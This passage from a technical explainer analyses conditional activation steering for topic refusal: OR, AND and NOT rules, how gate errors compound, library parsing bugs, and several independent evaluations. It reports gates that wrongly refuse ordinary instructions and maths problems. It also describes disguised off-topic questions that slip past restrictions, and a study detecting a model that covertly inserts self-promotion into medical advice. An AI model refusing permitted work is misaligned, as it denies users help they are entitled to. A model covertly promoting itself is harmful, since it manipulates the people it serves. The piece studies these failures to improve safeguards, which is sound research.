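Siu and colleagues criticise word matching more generally. One version they discuss looks for typical first words of a refusal, such as "I", so it would flag "I can do that!" and miss a refusal that begins with "Here's why". CAST's detector searches the whole answer, so it would catch the second case if the refusal goes on to say "I cannot help", but it also flags helpful answers that contain a listed word anywhere. Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier method that used a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge the answers. This takes more computation, but a judge can distinguish a refusal from an answer that only mentions harm.

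The AISteer360 code already prints whether each prompt met the condition. Counting those decisions on labelled prompts would give the gate's hit rate and false-trigger rate directly, without a refusal detector or any assumption about independence. An operator should record these decisions separately from the refusals, because the gate needs improving if it misses a legal question, but the refusal vector needs improving if the gate triggers and the model still answers.

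## Combining conditions with OR and AND

A company that doesn't want its assistant to give legal advice may also want it to refuse hate speech. CAST can cover both with one rule because each gate outputs a yes or no, which software can combine with logical operators. Lee and colleagues describe and test OR and negation ("if not legal, then refuse"). Their library also accepts AND rules, but they report no experiments with them. Errors in each gate can carry over into the combined rule, so a rule built from five fairly accurate gates can still be inaccurate.

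### OR: one condition is enough

Each category *i* keeps its own condition vector *c*, layer *k*, threshold θ and comparison direction. Its test gives

$$g_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\bar h_{k_i},\mathrm{proj}_{c_i}\bar h_{k_i}) \text{ is on the chosen side of } \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the OR rule fires if at least one test does:

$$G_{\text{OR}}=\max(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

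The software has to convert each score to a yes or no before combining them. On Hermes 2 Pro, the legal condition is met when the score is below 0.021 at layer 4, and the hate speech condition is met when the score is above 0.029 at layer 7. Taking the average or the larger of the two scores would be meaningless, since a low score counts as legal and a high score counts as hateful.

Suppose the rule is "if hate speech or legal, then refuse" and the prompt is "Write three aspects of copyright law". With the published settings and two invented scores, the prompt goes through these steps:

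1. At layer 4, the software averages the hidden states and scores them against the legal vector. The score is 0.018, which is below 0.021, so it stores a yes for legal.
2. At layer 7, it averages the hidden states again and scores them against the hate speech vector. The score is 0.022, which is not above 0.029, so it stores a no for hate speech.
3. At layer 15, the first behavior layer, it evaluates the rule. One yes is enough, so it adds the refusal vector there and at layers 17 to 24, and does the same for every token of the answer.

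A hateful prompt would get its yes three layers later than a legal one, but still well before layer 15.

### OR results and conflicting rules

Lee and colleagues tried OR rules on the same categories as their single-category gates. On Hermes 2 Pro, they combined conditions such as hate speech and legal opinions to make the model refuse both kinds of request. Llama 3.1 8B already refuses many requests about crime and hate speech. They added legal and health conditions to these existing refusals, and the model then refused requests in all four categories while still responding to benign prompts.

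The Llama result is close to what an operator would want. But the benign prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the result doesn't show how the combined rule treats harmless prompts that mention law or medicine.

Lee and colleagues also tested sets of rules that add refusal for some categories and lift it for others. These sets can change which categories a model refuses, but they generally found that lifting refusal can weaken the added refusals, because the conditions may conflict. This probably happens when a prompt triggers both kinds of rule, which push the model in opposite directions. With the settings published for Llama 3.1, the two pushes have about the same total size, so they would roughly cancel. If the lifting rule wrongly fired on 10% of legal prompts, the model might answer most of that 10%. An operator could avoid this by ignoring the lifting rule whenever a refusal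 rule fires.

### AND: every condition has to hold

A pharmacy might want its assistant to explain what ibuprofen does but refuse to say how much to take. This calls for a rule like "if medical and asks for a dose, then refuse", which fires only if every test does:

$$G_{\text{AND}}=\min(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

An OR rule is satisfied as soon as one condition is met, but an AND rule can't be satisfied until the prompt has passed the last condition layer. If the medical test is at layer 4 and the dose test is at layer 7, the software has to wait for the dose test even when the medical test passes, so the behavior layers can't start before layer 7.

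| Prompt | Medical | Asks for a dose or amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can a ten-year-old take? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What causes migraines? | Yes | No | No |
| How much fertiliser do tomatoes need? | No | Yes | No |

If all the dose vector's positive training prompts were medical and most of its negative ones weren't, extraction would probably produce another medical vector, and the rule would test for medicine twice. It would be better to contrast questions within each subject. For example, "How much ibuprofen should I take?" could be paired with "What are ibuprofen's side effects?", and "How much fertiliser should I use?" with "When should I plant?" As with requests for legal advice, the CAST results provide little evidence of how well a gate would detect a type of question.

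### Why adding the vectors doesn't work

It is tempting to add the medical vector *m* and the dose vector *d* and run a single test on the sum. But the dot product of a hidden state *h* with a sum is the sum of the dot products:

$$(m+d)\cdot h = m\cdot h + d\cdot h$$

A large medical term can therefore make up for a missing dose term, which is exactly what AND has to prevent.

The offsets cause more trouble. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hidden states have length 10, that both vectors have length 1, and that having a feature moves a prompt 0.08 above the mean along its vector while lacking it moves the prompt 0.08 below. Suppose also that the two vectors are at right angles. The scores on the summed vector then depend on the two offsets:

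| Prompt | Score if the offsets are 0.40 and 0.40 | Score if the offsets are 0.40 and −0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Medical only | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| Medical and asks for a dose | 0.068 | 0.011 |
| Medical only, with three times the usual shift | 0.068 | 0.011 |

With equal offsets, a threshold of 0.062 handles typical prompts correctly, but the model would also refuse a strongly medical question that doesn't ask for a dose. With opposite offsets, the gate can't distinguish a dose question from a prompt with neither feature. If the two vectors come from different layers, their sum doesn't fit the hidden states at either layer.

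Another option is to extract one vector from prompts that have both features, so that the threshold search targets that combined category. This could work better than two tests if the model represents dose questions as a distinct concept. But if it only represents the two features separately, the extracted vector will be a weighted sum of their directions and have the same weakness.

The choice of negatives matters here too. Suppose both features are equally strong, half the negatives are medical questions without a dose, and the other half ask for non-medical amounts. With `pca_pairwise`, every mixture of the two directions then has the same variance, so PCA does not favor the right one. If a third of the negatives instead have neither feature and the rest are split evenly between those two kinds, the direction that represents both features equally has three times the variance of the direction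 that contrasts them.

Separate tests are also easier to reuse. An operator with ten condition vectors can write an AND rule for any of the 45 pairs without extracting another vector. For a single important rule, it is worth building both versions and comparing them on new prompts, including many medical questions that don't ask for a dose.

### Writing rules in the library

In Lee's library, the function `multisteer()` takes a list of condition vectors, a list of behavior vectors, their settings, and one or more rules written as text. C1 is the first condition vector and B1 the first behavior vector. The code that evaluates the rules handles simple ones correctly, but it can misread longer ones:

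| Rule | When the code applies B1 |
|---|---|
| `if C1 then B1` | C1 holds |
| `if C1 or C2 then B1` | C1 or C2 holds |
| `if C1 and C2 then B1` | Both hold |
| `if C1 and C2 or C3 then B1` | Any of the three holds |
| `if (C1 or C2) and C3 then B1` | C3 holds |
| `if not C1 then B1` | Never |

If the word "or" appears anywhere in the condition, the code treats the whole rule as an OR. Brackets stay attached to the condition names, so the code doesn't recognise "(C1" or "C2)" and counts both as unmet. It gives no warning in either case. (For negation, an operator has to reverse the condition's comparison direction.)

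The code marks each condition as unmet until it has checked it, so an AND rule can't fire before all its conditions have been checked.

The code goes through the rules one at a time and adds the behavior vector for each rule that holds. Suppose C1 is legal, C2 is medical, and the operator writes `if C1 then B1` and `if C2 then B1` as separate rules. A question about suing a hospital could trigger both, so the code would add the same vector twice, and a strength of 1.7 would in effect become 3.4 at every behavior layer. The single rule `if C1 or C2 then B1` adds the vector only once, which is safer because strong steering can make answers incoherent.

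The code can't parse "legal or medical, and asks for an amount" as one rule, so the operator has to split it into `if C1 and C3 then B1` and `if C2 and C3 then B1`. These rules express the same logic, but a prompt that meets all three conditions gets the vector twice.

Separate rules can also affect each other's scores. On the small Qwen model, the hate speech gate checks layer 11, one layer after steering starts. If a prompt has already triggered a legal rule, the hate speech gate scores hidden states that include the refusal vector. This could trigger the hate speech rule by mistake and double the steering strength from layer 11 onwards.

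The library's tutorial has a worked example on Hermes 2 Pro with the rule `if C5 or C6 then B1`, where C5 is legal opinions and C6 is sexual content. The example loads all six gates, but the other four don't affect the answer. It then runs one prompt from each category, which is a sensible first check of any combined rule. If the model refuses the request for a bank heist blueprint, the rule hasn't necessarily failed, because the model might refuse that request without steering.

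### How the errors combine

An OR rule fires wrongly whenever any of its conditions does. If the false-trigger rates are *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and the errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$F_{\text{OR}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)$$

If five conditions are joined with OR, and each has an independent 3% false-positive rate, the combined rate is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%. The rule would wrongly fire on about 141 of 1,000 ordinary prompts, compared with 30 for a single condition.

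An AND rule misses a prompt whenever any of its conditions does. With hit rates *h*₁ to *h*ₙ and independent errors, the combined hit rate is

$$H_{\text{AND}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

Two conditions with hit rates of 83% give 0.83², or 69%.

Real gates are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same model's states and their training data share many of the same negative prompts. Whatever the correlation, the combined rates have to stay within these bounds:

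$$\max_i f_i \le F_{\text{OR}} \le \min\Big(1,\sum_i f_i\Big) \qquad \max\Big(0,\sum_i h_i-(n-1)\Big) \le H_{\text{AND}} \le \min_i h_i$$

| Rule | Prompts | Share that triggers the rule, if errors are independent | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditions with OR | None of the five categories | 14.1% | 3% to 15% |
| Medical AND dose | Both features | 69% | 66% to 83% |
| Medical AND dose | Neither feature | 0.09% | 0% to 3% |
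| Medical AND dose | Medical only | 2.5% | 0% to 3% |

(The AND rows assume that each gate fires on 83% of the prompts that have its feature and 3% of those that don't.)

For OR, the best case is that the same 3% of unrelated prompts trigger all five gates, and the worst is that no prompt triggers more than one. An OR rule therefore fires wrongly less often when its gates tend to fire wrongly on the same prompts. An AND rule misses fewer prompts when its gates miss the same ones, but it fires wrongly more often when their wrong firings overlap. If both gates wrongly fire on the same 3% of unrelated prompts, the rule still fires on all of them, just as it would with one gate.

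The table also shows that AND reduces false triggers far more for unrelated prompts than for near misses. A medical question without a dose should pass the medical test, so only the dose gate can prevent a refusal. In a pharmacy, where nearly every question is medical, the AND rule would wrongly refuse about 2.5% of medical questions without a dose, compared with 3% for the dose gate alone, but the hit rate would fall from 83% to 69%. The pharmacy would probably do better with the dose gate alone. A general assistant has more reason to use both conditions because it also gets questions about fertiliser and flour.

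An operator can keep a five-condition OR rule from firing on more than 3% of ordinary prompts by holding each gate to 0.6%, since the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. With a sample of 999 ordinary prompts, this means setting each threshold at the sixth most extreme score instead of the tenth, which would give a rate of 1%. Each gate will then miss more of the prompts in its own category.

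An AND rule needs looser thresholds, because a prompt has to meet every condition. If errors are independent, two conditions need hit rates of about 91% each to reach 83% together. Lee's library searches for one condition's settings at a time, so it can't balance one threshold against another. But 600 thresholds for each of two conditions make only 360,000 pairs, and a computer can check them all from the recorded scores without running the model again.

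### Boolean rules in GAVEL

The best evidence on AND comes from a different kind of detector. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate, from the model's internal activity, which of 23 "cognitive elements" are present at each token. These elements include making a threat, creating content, and discussing taxation, and rules combine them with AND and OR. The rule for phishing, for example, requires creating content AND at least one of three others: telling someone to click or enter something, telling them to provide something, or personal information.

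GAVEL counts an element as present if its network detects it anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation, so its AND is looser than a test on a single token. All nine of its rules require at least two elements, but only 54% of the harmful conversations it detected had several elements at the same token. In the other 46%, the elements must have appeared at different tokens. The network learned from examples of one element at a time, so detectors trained on single features can work in combination.

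Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each, they had GPT-4.1 write 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They set aside a third of the harmful conversations for choosing thresholds. The table shows average results on Mistral-7B. AUC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags and the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag.

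| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL's rules | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
| One classifier per kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

The comparison with one classifier per kind of misuse is the most relevant to AND, because it resembles the choice between testing for two features separately and using one vector for both. For phishing, the single classifier fired on 35% of the harmless conversations, while GAVEL's rule fired on almost none. This supports the idea that requiring several specific features helps with near misses. But the two methods also learned from different training data, so the rules may not explain all of the difference. Rozenfeld and colleagues also wrote the rules for the same nine kinds of misuse that they tested.

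This test measured how well CAST detects each kind of misuse, so its poor result doesn't show that its OR or AND rules fail. The conversations had 7 to 18 exchanges, whereas Lee and colleagues tested single prompts. Some of the failures also look like problems with the settings. For tax scams, CAST's AUC was 0.08, so its score separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing the comparison would give 0.92. For online shopping scams, the AUC was 0.94, yet CAST fired on 96% of the harmless conversations, so the threshold was probably far off. These results are still a serious warning that a gate's settings can fail badly on unfamiliar text.

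Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested GAVEL on conversations in which a model slips self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL detected 73% of these conversations by checking for trust-building together with a healthcare topic, while GPT-4, judging the text, detected 24%.

GAVEL made more mistakes on ordinary conversations than on the generated harmless ones. It fired on 0.8% of conversations in DialogueSum, a public collection of dialogues, and on 8.8% of those in UltraChat, which contains chats with an AI assistant. If a conversation counted as a false trigger when any of the nine rules fired, 8.8% is about what OR would produce from nine independent rules that each fire wrongly 1% of the time.

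## Refusing everything outside one subject with NOT

With NOT, an operator can build a health-only assistant from a single health vector and the rule "if not health, then refuse". An OR rule can't do this, because no list of forbidden subjects would cover everything else users might ask about. But under NOT, the model refuses any health question the gate misses, so an existing gate usually needs a new threshold.

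### Reversing the comparison

Negation keeps the condition vector, layer and threshold and reverses the comparison direction. If *g* is the original gate's decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reversed gate gives

$$g_{\text{NOT}}=1-g$$

On Hermes 2 Pro, the published health gate fires when the score at layer 4 is above 0.014. Suppose a question about knee pain scores 0.019 and a request for a poem scores 0.010. The original gate makes the model refuse the knee question, and the reversed gate makes it refuse the poem.

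A reversed gate fires on exactly the prompts that didn't trigger the original, a property Lee and colleagues call *duality*. They point out that reversing the harmfulness gate would make a model refuse harmless prompts.

The NOT condition is the exact complement of the original only if the gate uses a single layer. A gate that combines layers triggers when any one of them passes, so a prompt that scores above the threshold at one layer and below it at another would trigger both the original condition and its negation.

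Permitting two subjects, such as health and nutrition, takes two reversed conditions joined with AND, so that the model refuses if the prompt is not about health and not about nutrition. Joining them with OR would make the model refuse every prompt that isn't about both. Each added subject also increases the chance that the model answers an unrelated prompt. If the check for each of the two subjects wrongly matches 3% of unrelated prompts, and the errors are independent, the model answers 5.9% of them.

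A reversed gate has no exception for ordinary conversation either. "Hello", "thanks" and "can you say that in Spanish?" aren't about health, so a strict health-only gate should refuse them when they are sent on their own.

### The errors change places

Take a health gate with a hit rate of 83% and a false-trigger rate of 3%, and assume that the refusal vector always works and that the unsteered model answers everything:

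| Rule | Health questions refused | Other questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| If health, then refuse | 83% | 3% |
| If not health, then refuse | 17% | 97% |

The reversed gate lets through only 3% of the questions it should block, but it refuses 17% of the health questions it should allow. If 900 of every 1,000 questions are about health, it wrongly refuses 153 and wrongly lets through 3, which few operators would accept.

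Moving the threshold can reduce the wrong refusals, at a price. The table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do:

| Health questions refused | Other questions answered | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3% | 153 | 3 |
| 5% | 12% | 45 | 12 |
| 1% | 31% | 9 | 31 |

A threshold tuned for refusing a subject should be chosen again for permitting only that subject. Swapping the two lists of prompts and repeating the F1 search is a poor way to do this, because the search tends to pick a threshold at which the gate fires in doubtful cases. When the gate is reversed, firing means refusing a question that may well be about health, the permitted subject.

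It is better to fix the share of permitted questions that the operator is willing to refuse. The method is the same as for a target false-trigger rate, but it uses a sample of real health questions. The sample should also include greetings and follow-up questions if the assistant has to handle them. The operator can then measure how many unrelated prompts get through. If too many do, the condition vector needs improving.

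Lee and colleagues list one threshold for each category and model, so they appear to have used the same threshold to refuse a category and to permit only that category.

### Restricting a model to one category

Lee and colleagues tested this kind of rule with each of their five topic vectors. In each test, the model was supposed to respond only to the target category. Refusals in the other categories increased by different amounts.

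They then added four categories that were not used in training: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The restriction worked on these too. They attribute this to the reversed gate refusing anything that doesn't match the target, whether or not similar prompts appeared in training. This is the main advantage over an OR rule, which can't refuse a subject that has no condition vector.

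Financial advice is probably the most informative of the four, because chat models often refuse requests for malware even without steering. All four come from the same safety benchmark as the original five categories, so source code, other languages and long pasted emails would be a harder test.

Unfamiliar text may also sometimes match. The gate only checks whether a similarity score is above 0.014, and about 37% of random directions would pass. Hidden states aren't random, but a prompt doesn't need much in common with the health vector to pass as a health question.

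Lee and colleagues compared categories by how much refusals rose outside the permitted one. A model that refused every prompt would do best on this measure, which leaves out the share of permitted questions the model still answers. For a health assistant, that share is at least as important.

### Why hate speech worked better than law

The model refused other categories more effectively when it was restricted to hate speech than when it was restricted to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to hate speech being further in meaning from the other categories, which makes the boundary around it clearer.

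To measure this, they used a sentence transformer, a separate model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They took the target category's training prompts and the test prompts of all the other categories, and averaged the cosine distance over the pairs:

$$D=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{x\in A}\sum_{y\in B}\big(1-\cos(e_x,e_y)\big)$$

Here *A* contains the target category's training prompts, *B* contains the other categories' test prompts, and *e* is a prompt's vector from the sentence transformer. With 700 prompts in *A* and 500 in each of the five other original categories, the average covers 1.75 million pairs.

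Categories with a larger average distance showed a larger rise in refusals elsewhere. Millions of pairs make each distance precise, but the correlation rests on five target categories. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing the same five vectors on unseen categories adds some support but no new targets.

The model's existing refusals could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 60% of hate speech, 50% of crime planning and nothing else. If law is the permitted subject, the average refusal rate for the five other categories starts at 22% and can rise by at most 78 points. If hate speech is the permitted subject, the average starts at 10% and can rise by 90 points. Hate speech would then show the larger increase even if both gates were perfect.

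The idea is still plausible, and measuring the distance before building a gate takes little compute. It helps to check the nearest subjects as well as the average, because a high average could hide them. Health is far from poetry and malware, but much closer to questions about pets' illnesses, fitness plans and medical insurance.

### Compared with a system prompt

The obvious alternative is to prompt the model to answer only health questions. Lee and colleagues tested this approach by telling the model to comply with the target category and refuse the others. CAST did better in most categories, though they report the prompting result only as a single average. They conclude that prompting alone isn't an effective alternative.

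That was a low bar for models of that date. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used detailed system prompts to turn each model they tested into 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The prompts listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave examples of both. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions. A language model also rewrote these questions for each assistant so that they looked relevant to its job. The table shows results in English:

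| Model | Permitted questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B, without reasoning | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B, without reasoning | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
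| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Even with a detailed prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Lee and colleagues used, answered about three quarters of the undisguised off-topic questions. The best models of 2025 refused nearly all of them and still answered nearly all permitted questions. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen 3 8B is about as large as Llama 3.1 8B. CAST's advantage over prompting in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform prompting on newer models.

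The wording of the prompt also affects which questions a model refuses. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message telling the model to focus on the system prompt. With this reminder, Llama 3.3 70B refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions and 85.4% of disguised ones, and still answered 98.3% of permitted questions. But on Gemma 3 27B, the same reminder cut the share of permitted questions answered from 73.7% to 37.1%.

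Disguised questions would probably be a problem for CAST too. If a user wraps a chess problem in several sentences about a patient, most of the tokens in the average concern health, so a health-only gate may well not trigger a refusal.

Lei and colleagues also tried unconditional activation steering on top of the system prompt. For each of two assistants, they extracted a vector by contrasting the normal system prompt with one that reversed its rules. On Qwen 3 4B, steering raised the bank assistant's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 50.0% to 70.3%, but lowered the share of permitted questions it answered from 97.1% to 91.4%. They conclude that steering helps little overall. Adding a condition might prevent some of the lost answers, but they didn't test one.

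An operator who can retrain the model has further options. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compares prompting with several kinds of training across three model families. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results when varied examples of irrelevant requests were available. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states on unwanted requests, did quite well when the examples were less varied.

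### Making an exception with AND NOT

NOT can also carve an exception out of a refusal rule. A company may want its assistant to refuse legal questions but still summarise a contract that an employee pastes in. The rule is "if legal and not a request to summarise a supplied document, then refuse":

$$G=\min(g_{\text{legal}},\;1-g_{\text{summary}})$$

| Prompt | Legal | Asks to summarise a supplied document | Refuse |
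|---|---|---|---|
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarise the law on deposits. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarise the lease below. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summarise the recipe below. | No | Yes | No |

Without NOT, the operator would need a condition for every other kind of legal request, such as a request for advice, a draft letter or an explanation of a statute. To express NOT in Lee's library, the operator reverses the comparison for the summary condition and writes `if C1 and C2 then B1`.

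Suppose each of the two original gates has a hit rate of 83% and a false-trigger rate of 3%, with independent errors. With the legal gate alone, the model would refuse 83% of requests to summarise a legal document. The exception cuts this to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14%. It also lowers the refusal rate for other legal requests from 83% to 80.5%, because the summary gate sometimes fires on them by mistake.

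Training the summary vector takes more care than collecting prompts that contain the word "summarise". The positive examples should be requests to summarise supplied documents, both legal and non-legal, so that the vector doesn't represent law. The negatives need three kinds of near miss, again on both legal and other subjects:

- A supplied document with a different task, such as a lease followed by "Can I leave early?"
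- A request for a summary without a document, such as "Summarise copyright law."
- A mixed request, such as "Summarise this lease and tell me whether I can withhold rent."

The published CAST prompts can't supply these examples, because their requests for legal summaries come without a document.

Averaging over all tokens would probably make the model refuse some requests that the exception should allow. If a user pastes a long contract and adds a short request for a summary, the legal gate would probably fire on the contract while the summary gate failed to fire on the request. A simple remedy is to score the instruction separately and use ordinary software to check whether the user has supplied a document.

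## Independent tests of the gate and alternatives to a searched threshold

Besides the GAVEL test described earlier, two groups outside IBM tested CAST in 2026. In one test, gated models refused between 0.2% and 48.6% of ordinary instructions, depending on the model and the topic. In the other, a gate meant for harmful prompts fired on almost every school maths problem. Several newer methods replace the searched threshold, but most of the evidence for them comes from harmful and harmless prompts, not from topics such as law or medicine.

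### Five topics on six models

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ran CAST's released code on six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using Lee's dataset and the same five topics. They evaluated each gate on 500 test prompts from its own topic and 500 ordinary instructions. They counted an answer as a refusal if either a small rejection classifier or a Llama 3.1 8B judge flagged it. This avoids the list of suspicious words in CAST's original detector.

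The table shows the percentage of prompts refused in the legal test:

| Model | Legal: unsteered | Legal: always on | Legal: gated | Ordinary: always on | Ordinary: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 48.4 | 38.2 | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.8 | 39.4 | 28.4 | 48.6 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.6 | 70.0 | 13.6 | 47.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 75.0 | 44.8 | 68.0 | 15.6 |
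| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 54.6 | 47.4 | 22.2 | 2.2 |

The unsteered models refused at most 1.4% of the ordinary instructions, so nearly all the refusals in the table come from steering. The gate makes refusal more selective on all six models, but three still refuse between 14% and 36% of ordinary instructions, and none comes close to refusing legal prompts reliably while answering everything else.

The formula applied earlier to Lee's results can separate the gate's mistakes from those of the refusal vector. It gives these rough estimates for legal and health prompts, shown next to the settings that Kasliwal and colleagues list:

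| Model | Layer | Threshold | Legal hit rate | Legal false-trigger rate | Health hit rate | Health false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 0.035 | 77% | 6% | 83% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.042 | 67% | 27% | about 100% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 0.040 | 16% | about 0% | 26% | about 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.045 | about 100% | 72% | 88% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 0.038 | 59% | 22% | 47% | 7% |
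| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.051 | 87% | 7% | 92% | 7% |

("About 100%" stands for two results slightly above 100%, where the gated model refused more than the model with the vector always on.)

On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal vector is a bigger problem than the gate. Even with the vector always on, the model refuses only 48.4% of legal prompts, so a perfect gate would raise the refusal rate by about ten percentage points. On Llama 3.2 3B, the vector works much better, but the gate misses about five legal prompts in six. On Gemma 2 9B, the gate fires on most ordinary instructions.

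When the refusal vector is weak, the refusal rate also understates how often the gate fires by mistake. Llama 3.1 8B refuses only 2.6% of ordinary instructions under the legal gate, but the gate probably fires on about 6%. When it fires without causing a refusal, the user gets a steered answer that may be worse than the normal one.

### How much tuning CAST received

Kasliwal and colleagues broadly followed Lee's procedure, searching the first 15 layers, or the first half of shallower models, for the gate with the highest F1 score on training prompts. But they describe the search as separating harmful from harmless prompts, and list one layer and threshold per model for all five topics. Lee and colleagues needed different settings for each topic, and on Llama 3.1 8B even the comparison direction differed between law and health.

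The condition vectors probably differed by topic, because the share of ordinary instructions refused changes with the topic even though the instructions are the same. Some gates hardly ever fire and others fire nearly all the time, which is unsurprising if five vectors had to share one threshold. For crime planning, Llama 3.2 1B refused 65.4% of crime prompts and 48.6% of ordinary ones, both with the gate and with the vector always on. That gate almost certainly fired on every prompt, and checking its decisions would have shown this.

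The refusal vector may have been poorly tuned too. For models other than Llama 3.1 8B, Kasliwal and colleagues looked for layers and strengths that would make the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. In their results, constant steering reaches 39.4% to 92.4%, depending on the model and topic.

The C-Δθ paper tuned its own method more individually than CAST, which ran with shared settings. For C-Δθ, it chose a separate strength for each of the 30 combinations of model and topic, looking for the most refusals of topic prompts while the model refused under 10% of ordinary ones (15% for health and law). This is common when researchers compare a new method with an older one, but the results therefore reflect CAST with shared settings more than the best CAST can do. All the results come from a single random seed.

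### Changing the weights instead

C-Δθ has no gate at run time. For each topic, it finds a small part of the network that contributes strongly to refusal, with less than 5% of the model's weights. It then trains two copies of the model on prompts from the topic, changing only those weights. One copy learns to refuse the prompts (θ⁺) and the other learns to answer them (θ⁻). The final model adds the difference to the original weights θ₀:

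$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that C-Δθ dominates CAST, meaning that it better combines refusing topic prompts with answering ordinary ones. Their results support this for crime planning, where C-Δθ is better on both counts for four of the six models, but not for law and health. In the twelve comparisons on those two topics, C-Δθ is never better on both counts, and CAST is better on both in two. On Gemma 3 12B, for example, CAST refuses 47.4% of legal prompts and 2.2% of ordinary ones, against 36.2% and 11.8% for C-Δθ. In the other ten, the method that refuses more topic prompts also refuses more ordinary ones.

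C-Δθ also doesn't separate topics very well. Kasliwal and colleagues tested each edited model on Sorry-Bench prompts from other categories. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained to refuse legal prompts refused nine of ten health prompts, while the original model refused five. The version trained to refuse health prompts refused eight of them. They think this suggests that refusals on different topics share much of the same mechanism, which is plausible because the parts of the network selected for any two topics overlapped heavily. But an operator who wants to refuse legal questions and answer medical ones would see the extra refusals as a failure.

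The training procedure may explain some of this. Both copies see only prompts from the chosen topic, so training never teaches the model to answer prompts from a neighbouring one. A condition vector is at least computed by contrasting the topic with others. Kasliwal and colleagues didn't run CAST on the same cross-topic test, so there is no direct comparison.

### Maths problems that trigger a harmfulness gate

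Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested CAST on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using only harmful and benign prompts. The gate made both models refuse somewhat more harmful requests but practically destroyed their ability to do maths:

| Measure | Llama 3.1: unsteered | Llama 3.1: CAST | Qwen 2.5: unsteered | Qwen 2.5: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 93.5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
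| Safe but sensitive requests answered (XSTest) | 93.6% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 74.6% | 0.4% | 82.9% | 1.1% |
| Competition problems solved (MATH500) | 31.8% | 1.4% | 47.2% | 3.0% |

The accuracy figures put an upper limit on how often the gate stayed closed. Llama solves 74.6% of the school problems without steering, so if the gate had stayed closed on a typical 1% of them, the model would have solved about 0.75% of the whole set. It solved 0.4%, so the gate must have fired on roughly 99.5% or more. The same calculation gives about 98.7% for Qwen.

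For Llama, the grid search had picked layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. Kwon and colleagues show that with these settings, the gate classifies many maths problems as harmful. This is probably because the search selects settings only for how well they separate the prompts it is given. If those are harmful requests and everyday instructions, maths problems could fall on either side. Maths problems are often several sentences long and full of numbers, which may well affect a score based on an average over all tokens.

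By contrast, the same Llama model refused at most 2.6% of ordinary instructions with each of the five gates from Kasliwal and colleagues. The gates had different settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but a low false-trigger rate on everyday instructions is weak evidence of how a gate will treat other harmless text. The negative prompts, in both the search and the final test, should include maths, source code and anything else users are likely to send.

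Kwon and colleagues also tuned their own method on more relevant data than CAST received, comparing nine combinations of steering strengths on the same four harmful benchmarks they used for their main results. But this advantage could hardly explain a fall from 74.6% to 0.4%. The maths result looks like a real failure of the gate with those settings that more varied negatives might have prevented.

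### Averaging over every layer, with the threshold at zero

ALTSTEER's own gate tries to avoid dependence on one layer and one searched number. It takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each of the model's *L* layers, computes its cosine with a refusal vector for that layer, and averages the results:

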